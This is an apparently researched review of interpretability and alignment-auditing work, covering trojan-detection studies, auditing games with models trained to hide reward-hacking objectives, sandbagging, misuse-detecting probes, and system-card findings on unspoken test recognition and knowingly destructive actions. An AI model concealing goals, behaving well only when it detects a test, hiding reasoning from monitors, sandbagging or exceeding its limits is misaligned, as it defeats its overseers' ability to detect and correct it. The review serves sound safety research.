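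The team first tried 16 saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the network's decision. The task was easy because the images already contained the trigger patch, but most methods still struggled to locate the patch better than a simple edge detector.

The main experiment tested nine methods that generate or assemble images likely to produce a chosen output. For each method, 100 people looked at ten images per trojan and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. People using the best method were right 49 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for random guessing. The strongest methods came from research on adversarial attacks, which looks for inputs that fool a network, although one form of feature visualisation also did well. Other forms showed no convincing sign of working. No method helped people find the style trojans.

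One comparison bears on the idea of understanding a network from its parts. The team visualised the ten internal neurons most closely tied to the faulty output and, separately, the output neuron itself. The visualisations of internal neurons helped people less. Casper and colleagues suggest that a trigger usually activates a combination of neurons, and that studying single ones brings up a lot of irrelevant material.

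Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) describe a follow-up competition in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. One entry, an improved image generator, beat the 49 percent record. Competitors also had to name the triggers of four secret trojans, using any method. Five entries made 20 guesses in total and got 15 right, and two entries found all four triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Across both studies, people had found every patch and natural-feature trojan with the help of some tool, but none of the style trojans.

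The competitors had help that a real auditor would often lack. They knew which wrong answer each trojan produced, so they only had to find what caused it. Both entries that found all four secret triggers also compared the faulty network with a clean one. One of these entries, TextCAVs, represents a word as a direction in the network's activations and measures how strongly that direction affects a given output. It then lists the words that affect the faulty network's output much more than the clean one's. A flaw that had been there since the start of training would not stand out in this comparison.

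The trojan hunts are also debatable evidence for mechanistic interpretability, because most of the successful methods use the network's weights to guide a search for inputs without explaining how the network turns those inputs into outputs. Casper counts these methods as interpretability tools, but Greenblatt's definition, which requires building up an understanding from small components, would exclude most of them.

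### The 2025 auditing game

Sam Marks and colleagues extended the test to language models in 2025. They gave a model a hidden reward-hacking objective, which was to get high marks by exploiting flaws in whatever grades it, and trained the model to conceal this. Teams of human auditors then tried to discover the objective. Three of the four teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

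The game became a prominent argument for SAEs, but semantic search, a simpler method, turned out to do comparable work. Semantic search looks through texts by meaning instead of exact wording, and can be used on a model's training data without examining the model. In a discussion of Google DeepMind's negative results, Marks wrote that this baseline had changed his view. When a simple method matches an SAE, he wrote, one might conclude that the SAE's achievement is less impressive than it seemed, or that tasks that need interpretability are rarer than people thought. For semantic search he drew almost entirely the second conclusion, because it turned out that people could understand training data well enough without interpretability. He reacted differently when linear probes matched SAEs at finding spurious cues in datasets, because he considered the probe in that case to be arguably an interpretability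 tool itself.

Semantic search can find a hidden objective only if the training data contains text that reveals it. Texts that researchers use to plant an objective can do this. But if a model developed a deceptive aim by itself, its training data might not describe that aim, and semantic search might return nothing useful. The semantic search baseline therefore weakens the evidence for SAEs, but it doesn't show that semantic search would catch deception that develops naturally.

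Marks also doubts that interpretability's main use is finding unexpected problems. He attributes only about 35 percent of its expected value to this, and most of the rest to overseeing a model's reasoning when no data can isolate the part that matters. Auditing games mostly test whether tools can find unexpected problems. Another researcher in the discussion agreed that people can already answer many questions about why a model does something without looking inside it, but he still thought interpretability worth pursuing because that may not remain true of future models.

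Sheshadri and colleagues mention a game, from a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues, in which auditors who could only query the models failed to identify the ones that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities. Sandbagging is hard to detect from behaviour because a model that really lacks an ability gives the same poor answers.

### Agents as auditors

AI agents can repeat an auditing game as often as researchers like, whereas human auditors are scarce and can't replay a game once they have learned the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) introduced three such agents. One, which holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, found 7 of 10 behaviours planted in test models without needing access to their activations.

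*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a later test that included harmless models. A human working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. This was an easy case, because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing. But including harmless models matters, because otherwise an auditor could get a perfect score by flagging every model.

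*AuditBench* is the broadest comparison of tools so far. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, ranging from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour through either example conversations or invented documents describing it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. The four combinations for each behaviour gave them 56 models.

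The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It could always chat with the target and set the target's instructions, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. Each of the 13 conditions had 16 runs per model, for 896 runs in total.

Three of the extra tools get text from the target in unusual ways. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's answer. With user sampling, the target writes what the user might say next. With text completion, the target continues plain text outside the chat format. Each tool also has a "scaffolded" version, in which another language model writes many varied inputs, runs them all and gives the agent the results.

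| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Five tools read or altered the target's activations: SAEs, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Their average effect depended on how the behaviour had been planted and hidden.

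| Behaviour planted through | Training against confession | Five internal tools compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | 46.9% against 40.2% |
| Conversations | Weaker | About equal, near 34% |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse |

The four groups are the same size, so the gains and losses roughly cancel out. Honesty steering accounts for much of the losses because it led models to admit to faults they did not have, and the agent then pursued false leads. The other four tools average about three points better than chat alone, compared with 16 to 22 points for the scaffolded tools. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any of the four groups.

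SAEs did clearly help in one case. Some models argue against AI regulation when a user mentions specific legislation. On the version planted through documents and trained with the weaker method, the agent discovered this behavior in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The latents pointed to AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent then asked about those subjects. But the agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and text completion. This model was also one of the 12 that the researchers used to develop their tools, so the tools may have suited it unusually well.

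In another case, the models gave only positive feedback to users who worked at Anthropic. None of the internal tools helped find this. Scaffolded user sampling succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another, because the target model kept generating users who said they worked at Anthropic.

### How fair is the comparison?

The scaffolded tools had a practical advantage over the internal ones because the agent could tell them in plain words what sort of inputs to generate, while the SAE, logit-lens and oracle tools always read activations from the same 50 generic prompts. A behaviour that appears only with certain users or subjects may barely affect those activations. An SAE tool that let the agent choose the prompts might have done better. However, the researchers worked hard on the internal tools, including adding several stages of filtering to remove noise.

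The way the flaws were planted also helped the black-box tools. With scaffolded text completion, the agent found the behaviour in 86.6 percent of runs on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, and in 82.6 percent with the stronger. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to produce similar documents when asked to continue plain text. User sampling similarly produces the kinds of users that appeared in the training conversations. Both tools let the agent recover traces of the training data, which auditors in the 2025 game could search directly. Behaviour that arose in some other way might not leave such traces.

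The average success rate was only 22.2 percent on the models where those traces were weakest, which were trained through conversations and with the stronger method against confession. On these models, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which of their four groups best represents future models, so it would be a mistake to rely on the average across all of them.

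The agent also made poor use of good evidence. It never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When one target cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers, the SAE showed latents about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. It also misread evidence from tools that don't look inside the model. Petri's summaries accurately described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent mistook this for flattery. A more capable investigator might get more out of every tool, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of scaffolding to matter less as agents improve.

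*AuditBench* is evidence for Segerie's claim about deception, and its results could have contradicted the claim. Questioning the models usually found more than reading their activations did, though the margin is partly due to how the researchers built the tools and planted the flaws. However, the questioning had to go well beyond ordinary prompting, and it failed on most runs against the best-hidden behaviours.

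### Planted and natural flaws

Planted flaws are probably easier to find than natural ones. Casper and colleagues warned in 2023 that trojans create unusually strong associations, so finding them may be much easier than debugging a real network. Similarly, Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that training a language model on a narrow subject changes a small, readable part of its activations. An agent that compared activations from before and after such training could infer the subject much more accurately than agents that relied on prompts. This is one of the better results for internal tools, but the method requires an earlier copy of the model and a narrow change. A concerning trait that emerged gradually throughout training might be more diffuse.

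Auditors in these games also know there is something to find. A real model has oddities that nobody planted, so an agent that reports one may be right about the model and still lose the game.

But planting can also make a flaw harder to find. The models in *AuditBench* often revealed their flaws when asked directly, until the researchers trained them not to. A model with a natural flaw may have had no such training. Natural flaws probably include some that are easier to find than any in a benchmark, and could include some that are harder to find than any researchers know how to plant.

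Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore tested internal tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had Claude Opus 4.6 pick out unexpected responses. Claude then changed details of the prompts to find what caused those responses.

One example is a function called randomNum(max, min), which picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min. With the inputs 10 and 2 it returns a number from 2 to 11, but Google's Gemma 3 27B said 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the inputs a and b, the model made this error in 1 of 30. The names max and min had apparently led it to assume a range without working through the arithmetic.

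Each experiment of this kind provides a known answer to whether an edit would change the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues counted the answer as yes if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as no if it changed it by at most 15. Renaming the inputs changed it by 83 points, which counts as a yes. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, had to estimate the probability of a yes from the transcript alone, or from the transcript and up to five uses of an interpretability tool. The three tools were SAEs, activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders, which describe an activation vector in words. Karvonen and colleagues chose them because each had helped in earlier auditing games.

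None of the three tools improved the predictions. The result held for two target models and for predictors from three companies. It also held after an overnight run in which another model, Claude Fable 5, searched for better prompts and settings for each tool. Karvonen had led the work on activation oracles, so this was a negative result for his own method.

The predictor did use the tools' output. That output sometimes corrected a wrong guess, but about as often it lacked the relevant information or was misleading. It usually mentioned both the detail that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but almost never connected them. A language model checked the descriptions from natural-language autoencoders and found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

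Karvonen and colleagues' result does not establish that internal tools work only on planted flaws, because their test changed the task as well as the origin of the behaviour. In an auditing game the agent has to discover a hidden behaviour, whereas here the predictor could already see the behaviour in the transcript and had to judge its cause. A tool that is good at revealing a concealed topic could fail to identify a behaviour's cause even if natural flaws were no harder to find than planted ones. A cleaner test would hide natural misbehaviour from the auditor, but researchers would then need another way to know it was there.

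The study supports Segerie in a more practical way, because a purely behavioural method both found these oddities and tested what caused them, at a cost of one or two dollars each. Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone with access to the model could run the edited prompt instead of predicting its effect. They barred the predictor from doing this, and from altering activations, because either would have nearly revealed the answer. These restrictions also excluded the mechanistic methods that test causes directly. SAEs, activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders describe what a model's activations contain at a particular token, whereas circuit analysis is meant to trace how one part of the computation affects another. Whether circuit analysis could supply the missing causal link in cases like these remains untested.

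## Observation: what developers use on real models

In *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*, Segerie wrote that no interpretability technique was publicly known to be in production in a leading model such as ChatGPT. In January 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each published a paper describing such a technique. Both companies use probes to catch people who try to misuse their models. Both also compared the probes with language models that only read the text, which the studies of SAEs and linear probes had not done.

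### Catching requests for cyberattacks

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that flag prompts asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with a cyberattack. Security professionals ask similar questions for defensive reasons, so it is easy to block legitimate users. A second language model could read every prompt, but one as capable as the first might double the cost of the service. A probe adds almost nothing to the cost because it uses activations that the model computes anyway.

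The main difficulty was long prompts. Training on them cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so the team mostly trained on short prompts. But Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and the simplest probe, which scores every token and averages the scores, fails on those. Suppose a harmful request of 100 tokens, each scoring 4, is buried in 899,900 tokens of code that each score −1 (the numbers are invented). The average is about −0.999, and the probe sees nothing wrong. The team's chosen probe takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest:

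score = highest value over all t of (aₜ₋₉vₜ₋₉ + … + aₜvₜ) / (aₜ₋₉ + … + aₜ)

Here vₜ is the score of token t and aₜ is its weight, and the probe learns to compute both. In the example the result is 4, and the probe flags the prompt. Taking the highest value risks false alarms, since the longer an innocent prompt is, the more likely some part of it is to look harmful. One probe that used the highest single-token scores flagged 82 percent of ordinary long prompts.

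| | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | Chosen probe | Simple averaging probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.05% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.7% | 1.23% | 0.5% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.58% | 8.58% | 13.69% |
| Long attacks missed | 6.06% | 3.03% | 99.13% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 13.51% | 26.25% | 63.32% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 8.74% | 2.41% | 70.48% |
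| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 20.65% | 42.46% | 47.56% |
| Overall weighted error | 2.04% | 2.64% | 6.18% |

The overall error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Kramár and colleagues write at one point that a variant of their probe outperforms all the language models, but in their results it has an overall error of 2.50 percent, higher than both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also describe the performance as "comparable", which fits the results better. The comparison slightly favours the probes, because the team trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data, while the language models received only a prompt.

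The probe's advantage is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model. The team got its best results by using the probe for clear cases and sending the remaining prompts, about 8 percent, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower error than either method alone, although the error bars overlap, and cost roughly a fiftieth as much as Flash.

Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. The error rates they report come from test sets, so they don't measure how well those probes work in deployment. They also say their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

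### Guarding Claude against jailbreaks

Anthropic has a system meant to stop people from extracting information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version, which used language models as text classifiers, increased computation by 23 percent and refused 0.38 percent of real traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) added a linear probe that reads activations from every layer of Claude as it writes. They estimate that such a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, roughly 21,000 times fewer than the 8 billion or so that a small language model needs.

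They compared accuracy on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to break the defences, with every classifier set to refuse 0.1 percent of a public collection of ordinary chats. About 1.4 percent of the attacks got past the probe. The probe almost matched a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and did better than a classifier a third that size, but it flagged harmless scientific questions more often. This is a fairer test than Google's because the text classifiers had also been trained for the task.

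Averaging the probe's and the Haiku classifier's scores worked better than using either alone or combining the two text classifiers. The text classifiers' scores agreed more closely with each other than with the probe's, so the probe's mistakes were more independent. This suggests that the activations contain information that a separate text classifier does not capture.

In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier, and the outcome depends on both scores combined. Anthropic tested the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025 in a shadow deployment, a trial in which a new system runs alongside the existing one. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05 percent of traffic for refusal. The system used about a fortieth of the computation that a single text classifier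 would use to read every exchange.

The evidence that the probe also made Claude safer is weaker. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts against the system with the probe. They found five in 569,000 against an earlier two-stage system without one. At that rate, one would expect 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, so the difference could easily be luck. The earlier system also refused slightly less traffic, at 0.036 percent. Cunningham and colleagues' best-supported finding is that the probe gave a similar level of protection with much less compute.

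### What mechanistic research contributed

Both companies trained probes on labelled examples, which participants in the 2023 debate had considered the obvious thing to try first. Neither company needed an explanation of how its model recognises a dangerous request.

Research on SAEs did contribute indirectly to Google's probe, a working safety tool. Its design builds on the attention probe, which Kramár and colleagues credit to Kantamneni and colleagues, who had used it as a fairer baseline to compare SAE probes against. Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda worked on both papers.

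Automation also helped. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the better versions, tried about 2,500 probe designs. One reached an overall error of 2.53 percent. AlphaEvolve was optimizing for a numerical target, whereas Casper had said large networks would require an automated search for explanations.

Segerie's claim about production was probably right in 2023. As a forecast, it is contradicted if probes count as interpretability, as they did in his essay. If only methods that explain a model's computation count, it still holds for live services, since neither paper describes such a method in use. OpenAI's published safeguards don't change this. Cunningham and colleagues describe a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation concerns biology, and a second one that uses more compute to examine those that do. They don't describe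 either classifier as using the model's activations.

The two papers also count against Segerie's broader claim that it is usually better to do without interpretability. For detecting misuse, text classifiers needed thousands of times more compute than similarly accurate methods that use a model's internals, and both companies got their best results by combining the two. Greenblatt's preference for simple uses of a model's internals fits these results better.

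### Looking inside Claude before release

Anthropic regularly uses mechanistic tools in the tests it runs before releasing a model. It describes these tests in system cards, long documents that it publishes with each model. Much of the interpretability work addresses evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass and then misbehave in use. Developers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but the model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

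In September 2025, Anthropic looked for representations inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to recognising that it was being tested, and weakened them by steering. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests. Its good behaviour had therefore depended partly on those representations, which nobody could have established by reading its answers alone.

The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how a model's written output can mislead developers about whether it recognizes tests. Mowshowitz's commentary *Claude Opus 4.6*, which quotes the card at length, reports that the model was less likely than its predecessor to mention that it was being tested, an apparent improvement. But Anthropic added that internal and external analysis suggested the model could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so.

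In April 2026 Anthropic used SAEs more extensively on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not release to the general public. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the card, researchers trained an SAE on activations about two thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to estimate which latents most influenced a given output. The latents they examined had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". *Section 4b* of the same summary describes an automated system that regularly sampled transcripts during the later stages of training and monitored them with latents for reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress.

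This is close to the monitoring that Oliver Habryka imagined in 2023, and it faces the same objection. Where labelled examples exist, linear probes would probably detect these concepts more reliably. The latents are more useful for investigating a strange action, because listing the ones that influenced it can suggest where to look.

Anthropic repeated this kind of analysis on Claude Opus 4.7 later in April, and again suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested. In June, Anthropic reported in the card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Its interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware these actions were transgressive as it took them. This matters for choosing a remedy, because a model that knowingly crosses a boundary has a different problem from one that doesn't recognise the boundary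 and may need clearer instructions.

How much weight the finding deserves depends on the evidence for the word "aware". A latent labelled as guilt might respond to the model's own conduct, or to any text in which someone breaks a rule. Clear labels can be wrong, as the one for the living-room latent was. The evidence would be convincing if the latent did not activate on text about someone else's transgression and if changing the latent altered what the model does.

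Suppression experiments come closer to such a test because they change something and observe the result. They still need a control, because any large enough disturbance can change a model's behaviour, as Farrell and colleagues found with random directions. A change in behaviour can therefore be attributed to the model's representation that it is being tested only if unrelated directions of the same size have less effect.

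### Reading what a model is ready to say

In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers published a new tool that could help with unspoken recognition of tests. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. If x is the activation vector at some layer and y is the model's later output, the lens relies on

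J = average of ∂y/∂x over many contexts

The Jacobian lens uses this average effect to identify which concepts the activations tend to make the model output, whether or not it goes on to output them. Unlike the older logit lens, which treats a middle layer as though it were the last one, it accounts for what the layers in between usually do.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the representations the lens finds form something like a global workspace. Global workspace theory is a neuroscientific theory of conscious access, in which a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for report and deliberate reasoning while most processing stays automatic. The lens might show that a model is ready to mention a test even when it never does, which matters more for safety than the claim about consciousness.

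The researchers say that most of a model's processing lies outside this workspace, so the lens could miss anything the model does automatically. An average over many contexts may also misrepresent what an activation does in an unusual one, which is the kind auditors most want to understand.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on the paper as neuroscientists in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They discussed it with Jack Lindsey, one of its authors, in May and June, while the work was still changing, partly in response to their questions. This gave the paper outside scrutiny before it appeared, but it wasn't an independent attempt to reproduce the results.

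### Have the findings changed any decisions?

Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that interpretability be judged by whether its insights lead to concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research. Google's and Anthropic's probes clearly meet this standard because they affect which requests the companies block, but the pre-release analyses are harder to judge.

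Despite the finding about Mythos 5, Anthropic released the model in two versions. In late June the company corrected the card's summary to rate the alignment risk "very low" instead of "low". The rating rose to "low" in September, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, because recent incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. The models' behaviour therefore changed the official assessment, after researchers had spent months examining their activations.

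The release of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 shows the same priority. The main evidence of safety in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) is an automated behavioural audit covering thousands of simulated scenarios, which the company calls its most comprehensive alignment test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model keeps the risk rating at "low" and refers to the company's August risk report for the reasons. No release decision in this series is publicly known to have been based on a finding about a model's internals.

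Internal analyses may still have influenced how Anthropic trained its models or designed its tests, as the work on evaluation awareness was meant to do. Only Anthropic could confirm this, and almost all the evidence comes from the company. Outside evaluation has so far focused on other questions. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced models, had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and examined whether the model would speed up AI research. METR said that it did not assess the model's alignment.

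*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critical review of an earlier card, raises a related problem with the behavioural evidence. The models that evaluate Claude come largely from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Internal measurements could in principle provide a check that doesn't depend on another model's judgement, but language models often write the descriptions of latents, so the same assumptions can enter there too.

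Google's paper on probes concerns misuse by users, not Gemini's own aims, so it is not comparable to these audits. Anthropic remains the clearest case of a developer that regularly uses mechanistic tools on models it is about to release.

### Reading the written reasoning

Segerie's preferred alternative was to read a model's chain of thought, which has become a standard safety method. Part of its appeal is that anyone can read the text. Anthropic tracks how often Claude's reasoning mentions being tested, and OpenAI assesses how well people can monitor its models through their reasoning.

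The method works only while the model's written reasoning reflects what drives its behaviour. If developers penalise a model for writing bad reasons, it may learn to leave them out and still act on them. Segerie anticipated this, and wanted developers to keep models' reasoning in understandable English and train models to work step by step. In its card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic mentions its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought.

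Evan Hubinger, whose work Segerie had quoted, doubted at the time that this kind of oversight would work, commenting on *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* that a model need not write out its deception legibly. The system cards partly support him. Opus 4.6 could often recognise a test without saying so, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5's awareness of tests was "not always verbalized". The review of the Opus 4.8 card lists reasoning that never appears in the text as one of its main concerns.

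These cases count less against Segerie than they seem to, because his argument was about planning a takeover. Recognising a test is far simpler and may need no written steps, so a model that does it silently might still have to write out a complicated plan. Silent recognition still matters for safety, because it could let a model behave well throughout a test without any elaborate plan.

It is unclear whether newer models mention being tested more or less often. After reading the Opus 4.6 card, Mowshowitz predicted that later models would get better at recognising tests and mention them less. But according to *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of that model's card, Opus 4.8 mentioned being tested more often than Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview did. Results from the automated tester Petri showed the opposite, and Anthropic considered them wrong. Even counting how often a model mentions tests, a supposedly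 easy task, can give conflicting results.

In September 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, was harder to monitor through its written reasoning. This suggests that Segerie's forecast may prove wrong, although his estimate of 60 percent allowed a considerable chance of this outcome.

His claim that reading a model's reasoning works better than examining its internals was partly right. Reading the reasoning is easier, as he predicted, and developers rely on it widely. But it misses some of what internal analysis detects, and it may be becoming less useful in the most capable models. A direct test would give two groups of monitors the same cases of misbehaviour, showing one group only the written reasoning and the other only the activations, and count how many cases each group caught. The system cards use both kinds of evidence but don't report such a count.

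## Which of the proposed safety benefits appeared

Segerie rejected almost all of the twenty theories of impact in Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*. The table lists each theory with his objection, or the general argument of his that fits it best, and the strongest evidence since. The last column shows whether the benefit itself has appeared, and no theory gets an unqualified "yes". "Partly" means the benefit has appeared in a weaker form than Nanda described, or a simpler method did as well. "Not yet" means researchers have had a fair chance to show the benefit but have no good case of it. "Too early" means the evidence is too thin to judge, sometimes because the theory concerns AI systems that don't exist.

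| | Theory | Segerie's objection | Best later evidence | Appeared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seeing why models misbehave speeds up all alignment research | Depends on the other theories, and speeds up capabilities research too | SAEs exposed flaws in training data, but three internal tools did not help to identify the causes of odd behaviour | Partly |
| 2 | Understanding present models helps to predict future ones | Researchers explain abilities only after others observe them | No clear prediction about a future model | Not yet |
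| 3 | Developers check a finished model for misalignment | Auditors get answers by questioning the model | Anthropic examines internals before release, but no public decision rests on the results | Partly |
| 4 | Developers check a model for deception | Out of reach, and prompting would find it first | Internal tools revealed unspoken recognition of tests, but questioning usually found more planted flaws | Partly |
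| 5 | Rival developers trust each other because they can inspect each other's models | Governance work and public statements do more | Developers publish their own findings, which rivals cannot easily check | Too early |
| 6 | Internals show whether feared failures really occur | Other methods can show that a model is deceptive | Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more in some tests when researchers weakened its recognition of tests | Partly |
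| 7 | People train models to do the right thing for the right reasons | Supervising each step of reasoning is more direct | SHIFT reduced a classifier's reliance on gender, but so did deleting words | Not yet |
| 8 | When AIs help to train stronger AIs, people check alignment at every step | It is unclear what such a check would involve | Needs a training scheme of this kind to test it on | Too early |
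| 9 | An interpretability tool becomes part of the training target | The model learns to fool the tool | Mostly arguments, discussed below | Too early |
| 10 | People come to expect companies to interpret models before release | Other routes are more direct | Anthropic does this regularly | Partly |
| 11 | Regulators can demand more because tools can check it | Other routes are more direct | Auditing tools still miss most of the best-hidden planted flaws | Too early |
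| 12 | A field that understands its models understands their failures | Outreach, standards and benchmarks are more direct | Outsiders can use public tools, with unknown effects on the field | Too early |
| 13 | Better understanding makes people notice how little they understand | Interpretability fascinates people and draws them into building AI | Researchers publish low success rates, with unknown effects on attitudes | Too early |
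| 14 | Understanding black boxes must help somehow | It may help capabilities more | Too vague to test | Too early |
| 15 | People learn what a model knows and act on it themselves | Learning new things from weights is too hard | Results in chess and medicine, discussed below | Partly |
| 16 | Trusted AIs interpret more powerful ones | Speculative, and already dangerous by the time it works | AI agents audit models, mostly by questioning them | Partly |
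| 17 | Internals give warning of sudden jumps in ability | Researchers explain jumps only afterwards | No warning ahead of a jump | Not yet |
| 18 | Developers notice misalignment during training and correct it | A deceptive model need not contain a plan for anyone to find | Only Anthropic knows whether its monitoring during training led to corrections | Too early |
| 19 | Developers stop a training run that looks misaligned and try again | Finding a fault does not tell developers how to fix it | Anthropic used latents to watch for deception late in training | Partly |
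| 20 | Training favours models whose behaviour has a short explanation | Same as number 9 | Nobody can yet explain a large model fully enough to measure this | Too early |

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Segerie doubted that people could gain radically new knowledge from a network's weights or activations. His main example was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. The 2022 study *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* used probes to look for concepts that chess players already had, and many were readable from the activations even though AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Segerie pointed out that the probing had produced no new chess strategy. He added that Go players also learn from programs, but by studying the programs' moves.

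Two months after his essay, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) described a way to look for concepts that players did not have. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, came out in March 2025.

The method starts from the fact that AlphaZero examines many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers took the line of play it preferred and a worse line it had considered, and looked for a direction v in its activations that tells them apart:

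minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + …

such that v·xₜ⁺ ≥ v·xₜ⁻ at every step t

Here xₜ⁺ and xₜ⁻ are the activation vectors after t moves of the preferred line and the worse line, respectively. Minimising the sum favours vectors with few nonzero entries. In practice the inequality needs a small positive margin, because otherwise a vector of zeros would satisfy it. The method doesn't require anyone to name the concept in advance.

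Most directions found this way are useless, so the researchers filtered them twice. First they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, with random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control. This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. Then they measured how well the main directions in two sets of activations could rebuild v, one set from grandmasters' games and the other from AlphaZero's:

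novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every number of directions they used, which eliminated a further 27.1 percent. Fewer than 2 percent of candidates passed both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Without being told what the concepts were, each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

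| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 of 52 puzzles correct to 24 of 51. In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster put White's bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero moves it further along the diagonal, which draws a pawn attack from Black, and then retreats it to the grandmaster's square. The resulting position differs only in Black's pawn move, which exposes Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better, whereas the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn move.

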